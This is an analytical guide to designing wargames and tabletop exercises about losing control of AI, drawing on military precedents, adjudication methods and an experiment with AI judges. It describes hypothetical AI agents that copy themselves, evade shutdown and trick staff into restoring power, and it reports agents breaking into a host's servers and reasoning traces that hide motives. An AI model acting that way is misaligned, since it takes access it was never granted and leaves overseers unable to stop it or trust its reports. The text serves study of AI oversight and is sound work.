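Kernan answered the criticism at a Pentagon briefing in September (Department of Defense, *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned*, 2002). He said the event was primarily an experiment and that its live troops were available for only a limited time. In a real war, commanders would wait for a contaminated landing zone to clear or land elsewhere, but the schedule allowed neither. The controllers also deliberately pushed Blue into a risky raid to see how fast its commanders could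 plan one, not whether they would win. Kernan accepted that much of Van Riper's criticism was valid from the point of view of an opposing-force commander, and he regretted having used the words "free play".

The set-up also contributed to Red's victory. Live ships had to keep to training lanes near the coast, and the simulation moved the virtual fleet to match. Kernan said the navy would normally have fought from over the horizon. The organisers had also switched off some of the ships' simulated defences, which were firing at civilian traffic. A retired naval officer who assessed the losses for Red allowed for one such fault by removing every hit from an air-launched missile, which saved only one ship. That correction did not account for the fleet's position, so the sinking is weak evidence of how a real fleet would have fared.

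The organisers' defence is a good reason for restarting the game, but what followed still didn't test whether the new ideas would beat a capable enemy. The final report, in a passage Zenko quotes, concedes that Red's free play was eventually "constrained to the point where the end state was scripted", yet it opens by describing the event as the most extensive and realistic assessment of the command's concepts so far. Officials told the press that all 11 major concepts had been validated, although Kernan himself said that two of the four main ones were not ready.

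The unscripted part of the experiment produced the most informative result. Major General Dean Cash, who directed it, said that Blue's staff had not seen the attack coming, despite a new intelligence process that was supposed to give them a full picture of the enemy. Bell, the losing commander, told Zenko that everybody had learned from the defeat, and estimated that he later set up at least 20 teams to challenge his own plans.

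### The games before Midway

An older story about restored ships is less reliable than it seems. In early May 1942, the Japanese navy rehearsed its plan to capture Midway in war games aboard the battleship Yamato. *Midway: The Battle That Doomed Japan* (1955), by the former Japanese naval officers Mitsuo Fuchida and Masatake Okumiya, describes a simulated attack on the Japanese carriers by American land-based bombers. Okumiya, an umpire, rolled dice that gave the bombers nine hits and sank the Akagi and the Kaga. Rear Admiral Matome Ugaki, who was presiding, cut the hits to three, which saved the Akagi. The Kaga then reappeared in the next stage of the games. In the real battle a month later, American aircraft sank both ships and two more carriers.

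Peter Perla, among others, has questioned the usual account that Ugaki threw away an accurate forecast (*The Art of Wargaming*, 1990). In the real battle, bombers flying from Midway hit none of the carriers, and dive-bombers from American carriers sank them. Three hits was therefore closer than nine to what the land-based bombers achieved. Jonathan Parshall and Anthony Tully showed in *Shattered Sword* (2005) that Fuchida's account of the battle is wrong on important points, so his account of the games calls for some caution too.

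Bringing the Kaga back for a later operation may have been no worse than Kernan's reset. Fuchida and Okumiya also write that someone asked during the games what the carriers would do if an American fleet appeared on their flank. The carrier staff gave a vague answer, and Ugaki told them to give it more thought. If that is right, the danger that sank the carriers came up during the games, and the planners failed to follow it up.

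### Failures by part of the game

Weuve and colleagues call a game healthy if it meets its objectives and call the reason for any failure a pathology. They look for pathologies separately in each part of a game, including its objectives, scenario, players and analysis. Their guide barely mentions Millennium Challenge, but its categories fit the event well. The AI examples below are invented.

| Part of the game | Failure | Millennium Challenge | AI exercise |
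|---|---|---|---|
| Objectives | The outcome is settled in advance | The landing had to go ahead even after the fleet sank | Containment has to fail so that turn 2 makes sense |
| Scenario | Realistic options are missing | Red could not attack during the 17-day jump | Players can't ask the developer for help |
| Models | A model is used outside the conditions it was built for | A simulation of war on the open sea had to handle civilian traffic | A formula for the spread of disease stands in for an AI that picks its targets |
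| Players | They feel that their choices don't count | Van Riper gave up command | Officials stop proposing actions |
| Analysis | The organisers "declare victory" | Officials called all 11 concepts validated | The report says the game proved the need for a treaty |

Sorting failures this way helps because they need different fixes. A missing option requires rewriting the scenario, but an overstated conclusion can be corrected just by editing the exercise's write-up.

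The guide follows Perla in defining a game as valid to the extent that its process and results represent real problems and not design artefacts. A reader of the final report can't easily tell which they represent. In an essay printed with the guide, Robert Rubel of the Naval War College warns that senior readers may mistake a flawed analysis for a rigorous one and base important decisions on it.

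Time jumps are one of Rubel's main examples. When the controllers skip three weeks, they assume many decisions that the players never made, and the game becomes partly a story told by the umpires. Rubel thinks reports rarely, if ever, admit this. Dividing the game into separate episodes written in advance keeps it on schedule, but the players' decisions in one episode don't affect the next. The session also tends to turn into a discussion.

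Rubel distinguishes a game from a discussion by whether the analysis covers what happened or only what people said. Most short AI tabletop exercises are discussions by this standard. It is fine to report that most players expected a shutdown to fail, but wrong to claim that the exercise demonstrated that a shutdown fails, because nobody in the room tried one.

### The case against open play

Scripts cause trouble, but an exercise without one may end before anyone reaches the question the sponsor paid for. A dozen officials with no script can easily spend two hours on who should chair the meeting. Rubel compares military games with chess, which lasts until somebody wins. A defence game ends after three days because the players have to go home.

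In Millennium Challenge, accepting the loss of the fleet would have meant cancelling the landing. Kernan would then have lost the chance to try out a system that let the commander plan in flight while in touch with more than 400 planners and commanders. He considered it one of the event's most useful products. A loss-of-control exercise has less at stake, but an organiser who has waited six months for an afternoon when four deputy ministers are free will feel similar pressure to keep the exercise going.

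Open sessions are also hard to compare. By the second hour, one group may be negotiating with China while another is cutting the power to a city. If the first group is more optimistic at the end, the cause could be its members, its early decisions or a remark by the facilitator. Open sessions are hard to staff, too. Perla and Markowitz (2009), in *Conversations with Wargamers*, report that the Naval War College once used a hundred or more controllers and facilitators to run its large Global War Games.

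Free play doesn't remove design artefacts either, because players who can do anything will exploit the rules. Weuve and colleagues describe a naval officer who played a computer game with his radars switched off until the clock changed from two-minute turns to 30-second ones. He knew from the change that missiles were on their way. Players in an AI exercise who know that it ends at five o'clock may likewise gamble on a drastic shutdown ten minutes before then, because they won't have to deal with the blackout it causes.

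In *Is It a Wargame?*, CNA's lead wargame designer, Sepinsky (2021), offers a different defence of simple, controlled sessions. Sepinsky has seen rigorous games leave no lasting impression on their sponsors, while quickly assembled ones with light adjudication made sponsors think hard about their plans. On this view, a game has value if it leaves players or sponsors better equipped for their work. That is a fair standard for a session meant to get two ministries talking, but it is less suitable for one meant to test whether a plan works, because a misleading game can be very influential. Sepinsky also draws on personal experience, not a comparison of matched sets of games.

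### Designs between a script and free play

Most AI exercises probably belong somewhere between these extremes. One way to get there is to write branching injects, which means preparing several versions of the next turn and using the one that fits what the players did. The work grows quickly. With *k* versions of each turn for every version of the turn before, a game of *n* turns needs this many briefings:

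1 + *k* + *k*² + … + *k*ⁿ⁻¹

A four-turn exercise that branches three ways after each turn needs 1 + 3 + 9 + 27, or 40, briefings. Designers can avoid writing most of these by letting the branches merge. If every turn after the first has just three versions, in which the agent is contained, still spreading or out of reach, the total falls to 1 + 3 + 3 + 3, or ten. But two groups that reach "still spreading" by very different routes will then get the same briefing, which may suit one of them badly.

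Branching also leaves less evidence about each version of a turn. If 12 groups spread evenly over three branches, four groups play each version of the second turn. If each branch then splits into three and none merge, only one or two groups play each version of the third. Someone also has to choose which branch each group follows, and a facilitator who chooses by instinct is still steering the outcome, but less visibly.

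A related method is to play small games beforehand and use their results as a look-up table in the main exercise. Perla and Markowitz heard about it from designers at the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton, and note that the earlier games seldom cover every situation that comes up later. A team designing an AI exercise could run three short sessions on shutting down a data centre and use the results this way, but it would still need a plan for situations the sessions didn't cover, such as players deciding to bribe the operator.

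Another approach is to specify the problem but leave the solution open. For example, the organisers tell every group that the agent is at 40 sites. Each group then has an hour to write a single order to the operators, with no restrictions on its content. The organisers sort the orders into types afterwards, so they can compare groups without having suggested any answers. Once the orders are submitted, they can also show players a list of options and ask which ones they had overlooked and which they had rejected.

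The most useful compromise for comparing groups is probably an identical opening followed by free play. Everyone gets the same first briefing and writes down a first decision before anything else happens. After that, events depend on what each group does. The first decisions can be compared across groups, and the later turns show one way those decisions might play out.

If a group wrecks the scenario in the first half hour, the organisers can record that result, announce a reset and report the two parts separately. Kernan said he would have preferred simulations that the team could stop, wind back and repeat. Rubel would go further and let some games end with objectives unmet, then schedule follow-up games to continue from where they stopped.

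Players can also set the constraints. In the US Army and Air Force games that Perla and Markowitz describe, senior officials played first and set the rules of engagement, which say when force is allowed. A second group then had to follow those rules unless it asked for a change and got one. In an AI version, ministers could decide in the morning what a response team may do without asking them, and the team could find out in the afternoon whether that was enough. These limits would constrain the team as much as a designer's script would, but the team's difficulties would reveal something about the ministers' decisions.

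### A check to run before play

Designers can find many of these problems before running the exercise. For each finding they hope to report, they should write down its opposite and check whether any action open to the players could lead to it, tracing the action through every inject and ruling that would follow. If no action could, the finding is an assumption of the scenario, and the report should say so.

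Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Expeditionary Test* reports that Lieutenant General William Hobbins, who commanded the air forces in Millennium Challenge, said stealth aircraft had managed to "kick down the door" of the enemy's air defences. But once the controllers had decided to expose Red's radars to attack and switch off any that survived, no decision by Red's commander could have preserved those defences and kept out the forces that followed. Any strikes before 29 July would be better evidence, so readers need to know when the strikes happened to judge the claim.

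The next table applies the check to the timetable from the start of this section, with the three-option list added.

| Intended finding | Action that could produce the opposite | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Officials wait too long to close the sites | Ordering closure in the first ten minutes | Keep it, and define "too long" before play |
| A late closure fails | None, because the agent reaches 60 more sites whatever players do | Make the spread depend on closures, or call it an assumption |
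| Officials prefer to close only the worst sites | Choosing either of the other listed options | Keep it, but report it as a choice among three |
| Officials need a direct line to the developer | None, because no group has one | Give half the groups a line and compare them |

A heavily scripted exercise can often provide evidence about what players choose, since they could have chosen something else, but usually not about what works, because the designers wrote the consequences. Kernan's forced raid could therefore be a reasonable test of how fast commanders plan while being worthless as a test of whether such raids succeed.

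An exercise can pass this test even if the opposite result is very unlikely. To check how likely it is, the designers can give two colleagues the whole script, including the secret parts, and an hour to try to reach that result. If they can't, officials who haven't seen the script almost certainly won't. If they succeed only through an eccentric move, such as nationalising the developer in the first five minutes, the finding needs cautious wording. The facilitator should also see the rehearsal results, because a well-meant "let's assume that didn't work" during play can close off the only route to the opposite result.

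The check also helps in the first conversation with a sponsor. Sepinsky's team asks sponsors early on what they want to have when the game ends. A sponsor who replies with a conclusion, such as "evidence that we need a shutdown law", is asking for a demonstration. Rubel considers demonstrating an idea a legitimate use of a game if the organisers conduct it fairly. They can then script the game as tightly as they like, provided they tell the players and don't later cite the result as evidence for the law.

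## Who decides what happens: adjudication rules

Unless the designers have scripted every turn, somebody has to decide what the players' actions achieve. In the scenario with the 40 data centres, somebody has to make a ruling as soon as the players order the first shutdown. Most of the advice on how to make such rulings comes from the experience of military umpires, who have argued about it for two centuries. An experiment from October 2026 adds some measurements, though its umpires were AI systems.

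### Tables, judgement and who is in the room

In the 1820s, umpires of the Prussian war game Kriegsspiel used tables and dice to work out what a cannon did to a line of infantry. According to Epstein (2026), in *Thumb on the scale*, many umpires had switched to their own judgement by the 1870s because the rules were too slow. Hanley (2017), in *Changing DoD's Analysis Paradigm*, dates the rise of semi-rigid and free adjudication to the years after Prussia's victories of 1866 and 1870, when war gaming spread to other countries.

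The US Naval War College's *War Gamers' Handbook* compares rigid adjudication to chess and free adjudication to judging an art show. Rigid rules reduce the adjudicator's bias but make unforeseen moves harder to handle. Free adjudication is simpler to set up and more flexible. The college often uses it because games about operations and strategy depend on expert knowledge that no rulebook covers adequately.

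Designers also choose whether rulings are closed or open. In closed adjudication, the adjudicators decide among themselves and tell the players the result. In open adjudication, they work in front of the players, and the session resembles a facilitated discussion in which the players settle the outcome. This lets an official who has run a power network correct an adjudicator who hasn't. But open rulings also reveal secrets. For example, if the agent has already copied itself elsewhere, an adjudicator can't discuss the effect of a shutdown in front of the players without revealing the copy or misleading them. Open rulings probably also favour whoever is most senior.

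### One shutdown order, four rulings

Suppose the players order the owner of one data centre to cut the power at midnight. The order succeeds if the agent is not running there 24 hours later. The adjudicator sets a target and rolls a 20-sided die, and the order succeeds if the roll equals or beats the target. The chance of success is

chance = (21 − target) ÷ 20

so a target of 11 gives an even chance. All the numbers in this example are invented, and in every version the die shows 9.

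Under rigid adjudication, the rulebook gives a target of 7 for a data centre with a cooperative owner and adds 3 if the site has its own generators. This site has them, so the target is 10 and the order fails. The players point out that they sent engineers to disconnect the generators, but the rulebook has no entry for engineers.

A semi-rigid adjudicator starts from the same target of 10, accepts the point about the engineers, writes down the reason and lowers the target to 8, so the order succeeds.

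A free adjudicator has no number to start from. In this case, the adjudicator thinks a capable agent would notice the engineers and trick the night staff into restoring the power, so they set the target at 14, and the order fails. Another free adjudicator might announce the result without rolling.

The fourth method comes from matrix games, which have no list of permitted moves. A player states an action, its intended result and the reasons it should work, and the other players offer reasons it might not. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe matrix games as the usual choice when a tabletop exercise needs some structure for judging complicated actions. The wargamer Tom Mouat's *Practical Advice on Matrix Games* (2023) gives five ways to settle the argument, ranging from an umpire's decision to "estimative probability". Mouat recommends the latter for high-level policy games. As Epstein describes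 it, each participant privately picks a card with odds between 10 and 90 per cent, and everyone reveals their cards at once. In groups of fewer than about 20, the median sets the odds.

If seven people show 20, 30, 50, 60, 60, 70 and 90 per cent, the median is 60. That gives a target of 9, and the order just succeeds. If the most pessimistic person had shown 10 instead of 20, the average would have fallen but the median would have stayed at 60, which is why the median is used.

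| Method | Who sets the target | Target | Chance of success | Result of rolling 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rigid | The authors of the rulebook | 10 | 55% | Fails |
| Semi-rigid | The authors, then the adjudicator | 8 | 65% | Succeeds |
| Free | The adjudicator | 14 | 35% | Fails |
| Estimative | The participants' median | 9 | 60% | Succeeds |

Mouat also records the spread of the cards, which may be more useful than the ruling in a loss of control exercise. A group whose estimates run from 20 to 90 per cent disagrees about whether shutdowns work. The facilitator can ask the people with the lowest and highest estimates to explain them, and may learn that one of them knows about a second power line. Everyone reveals their cards at the same time so that the first number mentioned doesn't anchor the others.

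None of the four methods specifies how many rolls to make. Suppose the players order all 40 sites to close and succeed only if every site does. A single roll at 95 per cent, which assumes that the sites share one weakness, gives them a 95 per cent chance of success. A separate roll for each site, also at 95 per cent, assumes that the outcomes are independent and lowers the chance to 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13 per cent. An adjudicator who rolls once to save time is therefore making an assumption about how the agent works, probably without noticing.

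Each face of a twenty-sided die is worth five percentage points, so the die can't represent an event with a one per cent chance. Many of the AI events that people worry about may be in that range, and an adjudicator who rolls for them anyway makes them at least five times as likely as they should be.

### The adjudicator as the dominant player

Downes-Martin (2013), in *Adjudication*, argues that adjudicators are the dominant players in a wargame, though wargamers have often treated them as neutral referees. The adjudicator decides the result of whatever a player attempts, and everyone else must then respond to that result. Downes-Martin also argues that the common adjudication methods break down when a game explores a novel problem for which there is little experience or data, such as information warfare or a regional nuclear conflict.

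Loss of control fits that description at least as well. The author of a naval rulebook can look up how often torpedoes hit, but there are no such records for shutting down an AI that has spread across six countries and may be trying to keep running. The incidents of 2026 offer little evidence on this. The adjudicator therefore has to rule on a shutdown using their own theory of AI. Someone who expects a malfunctioning program will let most shutdowns succeed, while someone who expects a strategist will have the agent prepare for them. Players who leave believing that shutdowns are hopeless may have learned only what the adjudicator already believed.

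A rulebook doesn't remove this difficulty. The target of 7 in the example was also somebody's guess, made a few months earlier, and it gives the rulebook's author the most influence over what happens. Writing the guess down means that every group faces the same one, outsiders can criticise it, and the organisers can change it to see what difference it makes. But people can mistake numbers in a printed table for data.

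Epstein reports that Downes-Martin's remedy is to treat adjudicators as players and analyse their behaviour in the same way. In an AI exercise this could be fairly simple. Before play, the adjudicator writes down a few beliefs, such as the chance that a single shutdown holds and whether the agent would notice preparations for one. A note-taker records each ruling and the reason for it, as another records the players' decisions. In the debrief, players ask the adjudicator to explain the rulings that mattered most. The published findings can then include a sentence such as "the adjudicator expected most shutdowns to fail, and seven of the nine that players attempted failed."

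Downes-Martin also blames the habit of making the players' decisions a game's main output, and would record the reasoning behind them instead. Two groups may both order a shutdown, one because it trusts the operators and the other because it wants to look decisive in public. If the adjudicator rules that the shutdown fails, their next decisions will differ, and someone reading only a list of decisions won't know why.

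The British Ministry of Defence's handbook on influence wargaming (2023) recommends rotating the adjudicators, recording how confident they are, and comparing several techniques to see where the results agree. A team running eight sessions could give four to an adjudicator who thinks containment is likely and four to one who thinks it isn't. A finding that appears under both adjudicators is less likely to reflect only one person's views. With only four sessions each, though, the organisers would notice only large differences.

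This argument comes from experience and can be taken too far. An adjudicator has no side and usually gains nothing if the players lose. A specialist who has studied AI systems for ten years may have a better theory than anyone else in the room, and then it makes sense for that theory to shape events. The *War Gamers' Handbook* is less strict, telling designers to choose whether the player, the adjudicator or the analyst should dominate based on the game's objectives. But even a designer who chooses the player has to tell readers whose beliefs produced the outcomes.

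### Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising is the best-documented case in the AI field. It began as unstructured role-play, and a five-day workshop in Oxford in 2019 produced the first structured version. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, totaling nearly 200 hours.

Four teams usually play two governments and two technology companies. Each turn, every team commits to its actions without seeing the others' choices, and the facilitator then resolves them all at once. Each team can take any two policy actions its members think of. It also divides its research capacity among projects on a technology tree, a chart that fixes which AI advances depend on which earlier ones. The facilitator resolves the policy actions using dice, judgement, and each team's current budget and numerical scores for soft, hard and cyber power.

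The game is semi-rigid because the tree is fixed but the facilitator has wide freedom over politics. This structure keeps 43 games roughly comparable and gives players who know little about AI something definite to work with. The limit of two policy actions creates what the designers call an "attention economy", similar to the one real governments face because they can't attend to everything.

The same structure may also produce some of the storylines that recur across games. Gruetzemacher and colleagues list the relevant game mechanic next to most of these storylines, which helps readers check for this effect.

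In the game, governments usually react too late, and the world becomes less stable. The designers built it so that companies race ahead and create problems unless governments act early. Each turn covers about two years, and a government can adopt only two policies per turn, however much its ministries could handle. The outcome may well show how hard it is to govern a fast technology, but it could also result from the limit on policies, since a team with six actions a turn might keep up.

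Facilitators assume that nationalising an AI company is easier in China than in the United States. When the American team tries it, the facilitator may require extra checks, which represent opposition in Congress or a legal challenge from the company. The assumption is plausible, but the games' outcomes aren't evidence for it, because the facilitators built it in.

Several teams often reach the most advanced AI at the same time. Sometimes the others catch up because one team's breakthrough has become public, and sometimes because the facilitator introduces it as an independent discovery. In the second case, the teams finish close together partly because the facilitator decided to let them catch up.

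Other storylines depend more on the players. Treaties to slow down or share the technology are rare. When one exists, the facilitator may privately ask each signatory whether it will comply or cheat, and usually at least one cheats. The question suggests cheating to the players, but they could still choose to comply. No team in the 43 games delayed releasing the most advanced AI because of immediate safety concerns, although the facilitator explicitly offered that choice in almost all of them. This is among the more informative results because the rules allowed teams to delay. However, the players had victory conditions to meet and the game was about to end, which encourages gambles.

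The ending is more purely a product of the game's design. A die roll usually determines whether the final AI is safe. Gruetzemacher and colleagues comment that everyone should find it unacceptable to leave humanity's survival to a roll of the dice. They may be right about the real world, but survival in the game depends on a die roll because they wrote the rules that way.

A game's result can be an artefact of its rules and still turn out to be true. The designers made AI progress faster in the game than they expected it to be in reality, so that players would consider the possibility. By 2024 they judged that the accelerated version had been surprisingly close to what had happened, but nobody could have learned that by playing the games, however many times.

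Downes-Martin's concern applies especially strongly here because the three facilitators also designed the game and reported the findings. They compared notes between games, so their accounts are not independent, and they filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games. A fourth author, who had not run any of the games, led the session in which they compiled their conclusions. That helps with their recollection of the games, but not with the rulings they made during play. The facilitators also differed slightly in their rulings, for example on nationalisation and on how safe an advanced AI was. With a log of every ruling, an outsider could have checked whether games ended worse under one facilitator than another.

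### Epstein's test with fixed dice

Such a comparison is difficult with live games because one different ruling changes everything that follows. Epstein, a Monash University researcher who also runs the wargaming consultancy the Long Game Project, avoided this problem by ruling on the same actions repeatedly with the same dice.

The actions came from an exercise about a real event in July 2026, when AI agents working on an OpenAI benchmark broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The exercise covers the following six months and what investigators could prove about the agents' intentions. Its seven roles include the laboratory, the investigators, a regulator and the next generation of agents. Epstein used 378 actions, 42 from each of nine games. The players followed a fixed script, so they did not react to rulings.

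Each action came with a claimed chance of success and a list of reasons for and against. The original rules turned the claim into a target:

target = round((100 − claimed per cent) ÷ 5) + 1

In the rigid method, they then added the number of reasons for, minus the number against, to the die roll, up to three either way, and adjusted for the player's resources. In the semi-rigid version, an AI judge started from the rules and could adjust the result within limits, giving a reason. In the free version, the judge set the target itself and treated the player's claim as one more argument. The estimative version used the median of four AI judges from different developers, none of which saw the others' views. In Mouat's method, by contrast, the participants make the estimates themselves.

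In one of Epstein's examples, a player claims a 60 per cent chance of success and the die shows 10. The rules set the target at 9 and add 2 to the roll, so the action succeeds with 12. Under the free method, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro sets the target at 12 and adds nothing to the roll, so the action fails.

Consistency depended more on the adjudication method than on the choice of judge. Epstein had Gemini and Anthropic's Opus 5 rule on all the actions again about six weeks later. Under semi-rigid adjudication, the second run changed 2.9 per cent of outcomes for Opus and 6.1 per cent for Gemini. Under free adjudication, it changed 15.9 per cent for Opus and 13.5 per cent for Gemini. Replacing one judge with the other changed only about three percentage points more outcomes than rerunning the same judge, and nine games are too few to be sure of even that difference.

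A judge who starts from a rule varies less than one who starts from nothing, as expected, but the size of the difference is new information. If a session has a dozen independent rulings and the same judge has a 15 per cent chance of changing each one on a second run, the chance of at least one reversal is about 86 per cent. It falls to about 52 per cent if the chance of changing each ruling is 6 per cent, and to about 31 per cent if it is 3 per cent. In a live exercise, one reversal in the first hour can change what the players do in the second.

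The panel of four judges changed the outcomes of 40 of the 378 actions, turning 24 failures into successes and 16 successes into failures. Because these changes mostly cancelled out, the number of successes rose only from 271 under the original rules to 279 under the panel. An organiser who checks only whether an adjudicator is harsh or lenient overall would miss most of these changes.

Epstein then checked whether the changes affected the exercise's four published findings. The table shows how many rulings each finding depends on and how many of the nine games it appeared in.

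| Finding | Rulings it depends on | Original rules | All AI-judged runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A condition on releasing future agents is adopted | 190 | 9 of 9 | 8 to 9 |
| The laboratory gives outside investigators access | 76 | 3 of 9 | 2 to 3 |
| The next generation of agents resumes the old work | 15 | 6 of 9 | 6 to 9 |
| The investigators name a weakness in their own evidence | 11 | 8 of 9 | 7 to 8 |

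The finding about successor agents is the least stable, and it changed for every judge that Epstein ran a second time. A reader of the original exercise might have concluded that successor agents take up their predecessors' work two times in three, but under another set of rulings on the same dice rolls, they always did.

Epstein proposes counting the rulings behind a finding before arguing about the quality of the adjudicator. This is sensible and takes no extra work if the organisers keep a log. But the finding that rested on the fewest rulings, 11, hardly changed, so the count can't be the whole explanation. How close each ruling was must also matter. Most changes of adjudicator would overturn an action that needed an 11 and rolled exactly 11, but not one that needed only a 3.

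Two of the precautions that wargamers recommend did not work here. Epstein expected the panel's rulings to be least reliable where its members disagreed most, but the amount of disagreement had almost no correlation (0.02) with whether an outcome changed. The judges could also answer "not sure", an option Epstein borrowed from Mouat's voting methods, but none did in 1,511 rulings. A human expert asked whether an escaped agent would survive a power cut ought to use that option fairly often. Neither result shows that measuring disagreement or allowing abstentions is useless with human judges, who have different knowledge and can explain it.

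Organisers who use a panel of judges, human or artificial, should work out the chance of success under each judge's ruling and take the median, ignoring the raw targets. On one action, the four judges set targets of 14, 11, 17 and 12. These targets exaggerated their disagreement, because the judges had also added different amounts to the roll. The resulting chances of success were 50, 65, 65 and 75 per cent.

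The experiment measured whether rulings were consistent, not whether they were correct. The rigid method produced contradictory rulings zero per cent of the time, and would have done so even with an absurd formula. Its formula is odd in one respect, because a player with more reasons than objections gets better odds than they asked for. Live players would soon learn to pad their lists of reasons. Across all the actions, players claimed an average chance of success of 58.5 per cent, and the rules gave them 74.3 per cent.

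Another reason for caution is that the evidence comes from a single exercise. Epstein was also re-judging his own consultancy's game and has a commercial interest in adjudication methods. The AI services may have changed during the six weeks between runs, which would make their rulings look less consistent than they were. Above all, nobody has run the test with human adjudicators, who are presumably inconsistent too, though nobody knows by how much. An organiser could find out by waiting a month after a session, then giving the adjudicator the same actions without the results and asking for new rulings.

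### When the adjudicator is an AI

An AI adjudicator is attractive for a small team because it can referee 50 games in a night and write out a reason for every ruling. *Shall We Play a Game?* (Matlin, 2025) offers practical recommendations and safety considerations for using AI in open-ended wargames. For an exercise about loss of control, the main difficulty is probably that nobody can see how the AI reaches its rulings.

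A human adjudicator who rules that a shutdown fails can be wrong, but players can question the ruling and often learn what it was based on, perhaps an old incident or a favourite book. An AI adjudicator will answer the same questions fluently, but its answer may have little to do with what produced the ruling. One finding from Epstein's own test exercise was that an AI's reasoning traces, the text it generates while working on a problem, may not show why it acted. The same doubt applies to the written reasons an AI adjudicator gives. If so, the log that Downes-Martin's remedy depends on would look complete without showing why the rulings were made.

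Organisers can test the AI's stated reason for a ruling by changing the fact it depends on. If the AI rules that a shutdown failed because the site had its own generators, organisers can submit the same order for a site without generators. If the target barely changes, the generators weren't the reason. A free judge's rulings also vary from run to run, so organisers would have to submit each version perhaps ten times and compare the average targets.

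An AI judge has to rule on how another AI would behave under threat of shutdown. What it has learned about that behavior comes from training material that nobody in the room has seen, presumably including a good deal of fiction. It may also have to rule on a model made by its own developer or by a competitor. Epstein's players were scripted, so no judge had to rate the play of its own developer's model, but a live exercise with AI systems in some of the roles would lose that protection.

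An AI adjudicator may also change without anyone knowing during a series that runs from March to June, because companies update their models, sometimes under the same name. At a minimum, organisers should record the exact version and settings and, before each later session, have the model rule again on a few actions from the first. For now, semi-rigid rules with a human who can overrule the AI look like the safer arrangement. Epstein's results support using semi-rigid rules, and a human is useful because organisers can ask them to explain a ruling and then check the answer.

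### Doing without adjudication

Many exercises, like RAND's, avoid these difficulties by having no adjudication. An essay published by CIMSEC, a maritime security group, defends "simply talking about it" as a way to bring a new and poorly understood subject into a game. Its example is cyber warfare, which the Naval War College handled this way in a series of deterrence games.

A discussion without rulings is the right choice when the organisers want to know what officials would consider, whom they would call or which powers they think they have. Rulings don't help answer those questions and can distort the answers, because players who have just seen a shutdown fail tend to talk about that failure. A discussion is also more honest when nobody on the team can defend a ruling. Players may stop believing a facilitator with no technical background who announces that the agent has escaped through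 a satellite link. Gruetzemacher and colleagues note that some games use a "white cell", a separate person or group who only adjudicates, partly to prevent scepticism about the facilitator. A team that can't staff one is often better off with a discussion.

Without adjudication, players don't find out that their plans could fail. In a discussion, a plan to close 40 sites in an hour can go untested. An adjudicator can rule that six operators don't answer the telephone, so the players have to decide whether to send the police. Players also avoid trade-offs in a discussion, since a group that never runs out of engineers never has to choose between the hospital and the port. And they can hold incompatible assumptions until the end. One official may think that the shutdown worked and another that it failed, while both agree that the government should now inform its allies.

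An exercise without formal adjudication can still contain many informal rulings. When a facilitator says "let's assume the operators refused", that is a free ruling, and it is worth recording in the notes like any other. The facilitator can avoid making it by having the players discuss both outcomes, with ten minutes on what they would do if the shutdown had worked and ten on what they would do if it hadn't. Nobody has to judge which outcome is more likely, and any step that appears in both discussions is worth taking either way. The method quickly becomes unmanageable, because three such decisions in a row produce eight possible situations, so it suits an exercise in which one decision matters more than the rest.

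## Who plays, and what their roles tell them

An adjudicator can only rule on actions that somebody proposes, so an exercise's results also depend on who takes part. Organisers make three choices that are easy to confuse: whom to invite, which actors those people will represent, and how strictly each role brief constrains its player. For example, they could invite 12 energy officials to represent six governments, or 12 students to represent one energy ministry.

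The choice of players and the content of their briefs limit what the organisers can conclude. To learn whether a ministry knows who owns the 40 data centres, the organisers have to invite people from that ministry. To learn whether other governments would object to a shutdown, they need someone to represent those governments. They can report that ministers chose to put the hospitals first only if the briefs didn't tell them to.

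### From a job title to a secret objective

RAND's sessions are near the loose end of the scale. Players knew that they were senior advisers to the president and otherwise used their own judgement. The exercise in *AGI Animals Wargame* was also fairly loose. It adapted the AI Futures Project's exercise to animal welfare and added farming companies, campaigners, funders and the media. The organisers asked players to stay in character for four rounds of negotiation and gave them roles in fields they already knew, because someone who has worked with farming companies for years doesn't need a detailed explanation of what those companies want.

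A somewhat tighter brief gives players their aims but leaves the means open. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) had teams of national security experts advise a US president during a crisis near Taiwan. The president's priorities, in order, were to protect American service members, limit damage to an aircraft carrier and its escorts, and avoid escalating the crisis. Teams could choose anything from diplomacy to military strikes. But a team that accepted some escalation to protect the ships was following its instructions, so its choice is weak evidence of what its members themselves cared about most.

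Some briefs also give the player a character. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, simulated a nuclear crisis between two invented states. One leader's profile describes an "unpredictable, cunning, dramatic" man with a high tolerance for risk, who has staked his reputation on challenging the established order. The players were AI models, but an organiser could give a person the same profile.

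The tightest briefs add private objectives. Bartels describes documents that set out objectives, capabilities and red lines, and these can work this way if players don't see one another's. In the data centre scenario, a loose brief might say only "You are the energy minister." A tighter one could add that the minister's first duty is to keep the power grid stable. The tightest might continue: "Last month you promised the AI company a week's notice before any shutdown, and nobody else in the room knows."

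That last sentence will probably cause a delay and an argument. This could be good training, because officials do have to find out what their colleagues aren't telling them. But the organisers couldn't use the result as evidence that private promises to companies slow governments down, because they wrote the promise themselves. An official who had the loose brief and mentioned such a promise unprompted would be telling them something new.

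Detailed briefs are most useful for roles that players don't know. An American analyst who has to represent Beijing with only a job title may play a caricature, and another analyst may play a different one. A page on the role's aims and powers at least keeps it consistent across sessions and gives outsiders something to criticise. But for an official playing something close to their own job, such a page would replace the knowledge that the organisers invited them for.

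### Acting out a conflict or thinking about it

The forecasting researchers Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong ran the best-known experiments on role-play. They gave people disguised descriptions of real conflicts, each with a list of possible decisions, and counted how often people picked the one that was actually made. In one conflict, artists had occupied a gallery to demand government support. In another, professional sports players were threatening to strike over their share of revenue. In a third, troops had moved to a border after one country built a dam upstream of its neighbour.

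In an article for Knowledge at Wharton, Armstrong explains that the role-players first received a short description of their role and then read about the situation. This order meant they saw the facts from one side from the start. They then met the people playing the other parties and acted out the dispute, and the group's decision became its forecast.

Other people received only the advice to "stand in the other person's shoes". In *Role Thinking*, Green and Armstrong (2011) tested this advice on undergraduates and on naval postgraduates, whom they counted as experts. The table combines the main results.

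| Method | People | Conflicts | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgement without any method | Students | 5 | 27% |
| Forecasts by game theorists | 21 specialists | 5 | 28% |
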